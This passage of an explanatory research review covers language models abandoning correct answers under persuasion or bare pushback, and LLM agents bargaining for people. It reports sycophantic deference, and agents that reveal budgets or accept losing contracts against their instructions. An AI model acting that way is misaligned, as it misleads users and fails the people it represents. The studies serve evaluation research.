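| Xu and colleagues | Messages by GPT-4 | Up to 4 | GPT-4, 20.7% | Llama-2-7B, 78.2% |
| Huang and colleagues | Messages by GPT-4o | Up to 4 | GPT-4o-mini, 28.3% | Llama 3.2-3B, 96.5% |
| Nikeghbal and colleagues | One argument by the same model | 1 | Qwen3.5-35B, 17.5% | Llama-3.1-8B, 97.3% |

GPT-5.1 flipped on 23.4 percent of its correct answers in the last of these experiments. Larger models aren't always harder to persuade. The Qwen3.5 models flipped less as they got bigger, from 64.3 percent for the smallest to 17.5 percent for the largest, but Huang and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 flipped more often with 72 billion parameters than with 7 billion. The subject also matters. Across Nikeghbal and colleagues' seven models, arguments overturned 20.9 percent of correct answers in elementary mathematics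 and 80.8 percent in moral disputes, where it is presumably easier to make a plausible case for a wrong option.

In a second set of runs, Huang and colleagues asked the models to state their confidence on a scale from 0 to 5. When a model eventually flipped, its confidence had started at 4.2 on average and declined with each message. But asking for confidence made the models easier to persuade in 12 of 18 combinations of model and dataset, and GPT-4o-mini's resistance fell by 18.7 percentage points on average. An examiner who records a model's price after every message may therefore weaken the belief that the price is supposed to measure.

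A persuader could profit from this weakness without knowing the truth. Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 0.9, and a persuader can reliably talk it down to 0.3. The persuader sells the model a contract on the claim at 0.9, makes the argument, and buys the contract back at 0.3. This is a Dutch book over time, because the persuader keeps 0.6 whether or not the claim is true. The persuaders in these experiments did have the answer key, but they used it only to choose which false claim to defend.

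### Weak beliefs and deference

A model may flip because it was never sure of its answer, or because of sycophancy, the tendency to defer too much to a user's views. Xu and colleagues observed sycophancy directly in ChatGPT. In a quarter to a half of conversations, depending on the dataset, it agreed with the false claim in at least one reply but still chose the right answer when they checked. Counting those replies as flips would have greatly overstated how often it changed its answer. Sycophancy could still have influenced the check, because the persuader's messages were still in the conversation when the model answered.

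Deference is easiest to see when the challenger gives no argument. In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers repeatedly told GPT-4.1-nano "You are wrong" for nine turns, and its accuracy fell from 31.5 percent to a low of 19.1 percent. Even "Think again" lowered it from 30.3 to 24.6 percent.

*Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) reports that DeepSeek Reasoner V3.2 at first resisted the claim that the Earth is flat, but accepted it after the user made the dispute a matter of trust between them. The paper points out that much else depends on the Earth's shape, including navigation, time zones and astronomy. Later in the same conversation, an examiner could ask the model why it is night in Tokyo when it is noon in London. If the model gives the usual explanation, it has changed what it says about the Earth's shape but not the beliefs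 that depend on it, and an arbitrageur could use bets to exploit the contradiction.

Arguing for true claims as well as false ones helps separate the two explanations. A model that responds to evidence should move toward the truth more readily than away from it, while a deferential model will move whichever way it is pushed. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) applied the same pushback to right and wrong answers. The two models, with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, abandoned right answers for wrong ones about 42 percent of the time, but replaced wrong answers with right ones only 12.5 and 14.0 percent of the time. The pushback did more harm than good, although some of this gap may arise because a model that drops a wrong answer can pick another wrong one.

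The comparison also doesn't control for the model's initial confidence. A model is usually less confident on the questions it gets wrong, so even a purely deferential model might accept corrections more often than false claims. A fair test would compare questions on which the model started with similar confidence.

A model that never changes its answer would get a perfect score on a test that presents it only with false claims. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) used both misleading and corrective arguments and found a trade-off between resisting misinformation and accepting valid corrections. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) recommends testing separately whether a model gives in when a user merely insists and whether it changes a wrong answer when the user provides evidence.

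### Who makes the claim

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested newer models by changing who made a claim. They used two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna, and two of Anthropic's Claude 5 models, Opus and Sonnet. In the main tests, they took exam questions that a model answered correctly, then added a short statement in favor of the most tempting wrong answer. The statement came from the user, a neutral third party or a source that sounded reliable, such as an expert or a textbook.

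The models followed the user somewhat more often than they followed the neutral third party, but they followed the reliable-sounding sources much more often than either. They also deferred more to sources with better stated records of accuracy. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, a model that changed its answer usually sided with the source.

The researchers then told the models that only an independent grader, not the user, would see their answers. The user's false claim had about the same effect as before. This is evidence against the idea that the models know better and are only trying to please the user, although a habit learned from pleasing users could persist even when the user won't see the answer.

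In a further comparison, half the questions were ones the model had initially got wrong, and the added statement supported the right answer. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. Opus 5 is much less sycophantic by this measure, but most of the difference seems to come from how far each model trusts *any* statement in the prompt. Opus 5 adopted the answer of a reliable-sounding source only 27 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for Sonnet 5.

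How much a model should change its credence when a source disagrees depends on its starting credence and on the source. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8, and a source that is right 90 percent of the time says "no". By Bayes' rule, the odds of "yes" fall from 4 to 1 to 4 to 9, a probability of 0.31, so a coherent model should change its answer. If the model had started at 0.99, its probability should fall only to 0.92, and it should keep its answer. A flip rate can therefore measure the strength of a model's beliefs only if the examiner knows how reliable the model thinks the source is.

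It may be difficult to make a model less deferential without making it ignore good evidence. When Shapira and colleagues used prompts that warned models against sycophancy, the models also followed reliable sources less. They also set to zero the 1,000 weights that most supported sycophantic answers in each of two small open models. This made the models less sycophantic and barely changed their general abilities, but they also accepted fewer correct answers from experts and reference works.

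Nikeghbal and colleagues varied who appeared to have written an argument. In some runs they told the model that it had written the argument itself in an earlier session. This made every model flip more often, by 7.1 percentage points on average and by 18.7 for the smallest Qwen3.5 model. The argument was the same, so its quality can't explain the extra flips. They also cite a 2025 experiment by Kim and Khashabi, in which models often gave in to a counterargument during a conversation even though they could pick the right answer when they saw both sides together.

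### Stronger persuaders and fresh sessions

If models flip because they find an argument convincing, a more capable persuader should succeed more often. Nikeghbal and colleagues had each of their seven models read arguments by the other six. Which model was challenged explained 76.7 percent of the variation in flip rates, while which model wrote the argument explained only 12.0 percent. *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* (2024) had found that older models also differed far more in how easily they could be persuaded about moral dilemmas than in how well they persuaded others.

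The stronger models wrote better arguments, though the averages exaggerate the difference. GPT-5.1's arguments flipped other models at least 57 percent of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B's did so 24 percent of the time. But each model's average leaves out its arguments against itself, so Llama's average excludes the model that is by far the easiest to flip. Even if all seven models argued equally well, GPT-5.1's average would be about 54 percent and Llama's about 40.

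A persuader's skill seems to matter most against moderately stable models. When the researchers chose the most effective argument for each question from the whole pool, Qwen3.5-9B's flip rate rose from 45.8 to 69.4 percent. GPT-5.1's rate barely changed, and Llama's was already near 100 percent. Some increase was guaranteed, because the researchers chose the arguments using the same flips they then counted.

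Asking the question again in fresh sessions shows how stable the original answer was, but not whether persuasion worked, because the model no longer has the argument in its context. On a question with four options, a model that guesses is right a quarter of the time, so a single correct answer is weak evidence that the model knew it. If a model is right in ten fresh sessions out of ten but changes its answer when told "You are wrong", deference is a more likely explanation than lack of knowledge. If it is right in only six, it may not have known the answer well to begin with.

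In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) used this lack of memory to measure models' confidence without showing them their earlier answers. They found two opposing biases in Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview. The models became more confident in an answer because they had chosen it, which made them less willing to change it. But they also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them, compared with advice that agreed. A model can therefore change its answer because it overweights criticism, even if it was overconfident at first.

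### Price gaps between buyers and sellers

When two models bargain, nobody needs an answer key to find out who did better. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) describes the usual measure. If a buyer would pay at most b, a seller would accept at least s, and they agree on a price P, the buyer's share of the gains from the trade is

$$\frac{b-P}{b-s},$$

and the seller gets the rest. If a bicycle is worth $100 to the buyer and $80 to the seller, a price of $90 splits the gains equally. At $96, the buyer gets only a fifth.

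In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had models bargain over cars, electronics and real estate for up to 30 rounds. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. DeepSeek-R1 was the strong agent, and GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models were the weak ones. Weak buyers paid 1 to 2 percent more than DeepSeek-R1 did when it bargained with a copy of itself, and weak sellers took in 7 to 14 percent less.

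When GPT-3.5 sold to DeepSeek-R1, the average discount from the retail price was 17.4 percent, compared with 6.1 percent between the two strong agents. These discounts are percentages of the price, so they take a larger share of the seller's profit. On an item that lists at $100 and costs the seller $80, the profit would fall from about $14 to less than $3.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents bargained on behalf of 69 employees. In December 2025, the employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and their agents then traded without further human input. The company ran four versions of the market. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The employees later exchanged the goods as agreed in one of the all-Opus markets.

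For the same item, an Opus seller received $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price in the market was $20.05, so these differences are large. One person's broken folding bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06, on a seven-point scale with 4 as the midpoint. They also ranked their results from all four markets without knowing which model had represented them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. This split is consistent with chance, but with so few people the survey could easily have missed a moderate preference for Opus.

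In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 simulated negotiations over supply contracts. Only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. In one comparison, they paired GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini in both roles. The table shows the buyer's average share of the gains.

| | GPT-5.2 buys | GPT-5-mini buys |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2 sells** | 37.9% | 35.2% |
| **GPT-5-mini sells** | 52.3% | 41.9% |

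The stronger model did better as both seller and buyer. Against GPT-5.2, sellers using the weaker model did 14.4 percentage points worse than those using the stronger one, while buyers did only 2.7 points worse. Zhu and colleagues likewise found that the choice of seller model affected prices much more than the choice of buyer model, but in Project Deal the gap was about the same size for sellers and buyers.

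Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulates a whole market, including the search for a business to buy from. It measures customers' welfare and the agents' vulnerability to manipulation and bias. An agent can reduce its customer's welfare by choosing the wrong business or by bargaining poorly, so a loss of welfare wouldn't by itself measure a gap in negotiating strength. This market and the two bargaining simulations had no real customers who could have noticed a bad deal.

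### Ignorance, poor bargaining or giving in

These price gaps are weak evidence that the losing models knew less. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the facts a model received depended only on its role and, for buyers, on its budget. Some buyers lost money by revealing their budget. They were instructed not to reveal it unless necessary, but they often did when the seller asked. The seller then raised its offer toward that figure, and some buyers paid more than the retail price.

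Other losses came from a willingness to settle. Zhu and colleagues gave the same buyers different budgets for the same products. With larger budgets, the buyers tended to accept any offer they could afford, and the average discount differed by nearly nine percentage points between the largest and smallest budgets. A larger budget doesn't make a buyer know less about a product, so ignorance can't explain this difference.

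Loss-making deals are harder to interpret. Liang and Xu told every agent to reject contracts that would lose money, but one side accepted one in 19.2 percent of negotiations between models in the weakest group. The figure was zero for the strongest models. An agent that accepts a losing contract may have miscalculated its value or ignored the instruction. An examiner could separate these causes by asking the same model, outside the negotiation, how much profit the contract would bring. If the model answers correctly but still accepts the contract, it has failed to act on what it knows, like the models that bet against their own stated probabilities.

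Liang and Xu also varied how quickly a deal lost value for each side, which they call patience. All the factors together explained only about 15 percent of the variation in how the two sides divided the gains. Patience accounted for 90 percent of that explained variation, the models' strength for 8 percent, and information for 2 percent. The information factor was whether demand was high or low. The buyer always knew this and the seller never did, so the 2 percent doesn't measure how much an agent gains from knowing more than its opponent.

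Comparing the results with bargaining theory can show concessions more directly. When waiting costs the seller little and the buyer a lot, a rational seller should leave the buyer about 13 percent of the gains, but the sellers left 40.2 percent. In the opposite case, the buyer should get about 91 percent, but the buyers got only 70.9 percent. The agents had been told each side's cost of delay, so those in the stronger position gave up gains that their information should have allowed them to claim.

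A capable model can still tend to concede. Qwen3-Max is its developer's most capable model in the study, but as a seller it kept only 27.3 percent of the gains against GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro kept 47.9 percent when it sold to GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max. The form of communication also affects how the gains are split. When Liang and Xu limited two copies of GPT-5-mini to numerical offers, the buyer's share rose from 41.9 to 51.3 percent, so conversation had apparently been helping the seller.

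Project Deal shows that the choice of model mattered, but not why. Opus first asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65, while Haiku asked $40 and accepted $35. Opus may have known better what the ruby was worth, or it may just have asked for more. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had chosen. A vague instruction to be tough may have less effect than a specific cost of delay, which the agent can use to judge when waiting is worthwhile.

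To find the cause of a price gap, an examiner could change one thing at a time. Suppose two equally strong agents usually agree on $90 for the bicycle, but a weak buyer pays a strong seller $96. The examiner could first tell the buyer that the seller would accept $80. If the price falls to $90, the buyer had been overpaying because it lacked that information. If the price stays at $96, the examiner could replace the seller with a simple program that starts at $100 and lowers its price by $1 a round until it reaches $90. A buyer who knows this schedule, has time to wait and still accepts $96 is giving in too early. If the buyer waits for $90, the strong seller was probably winning through its offers or its arguments, and a rerun with only numerical offers would show how much the arguments contributed.
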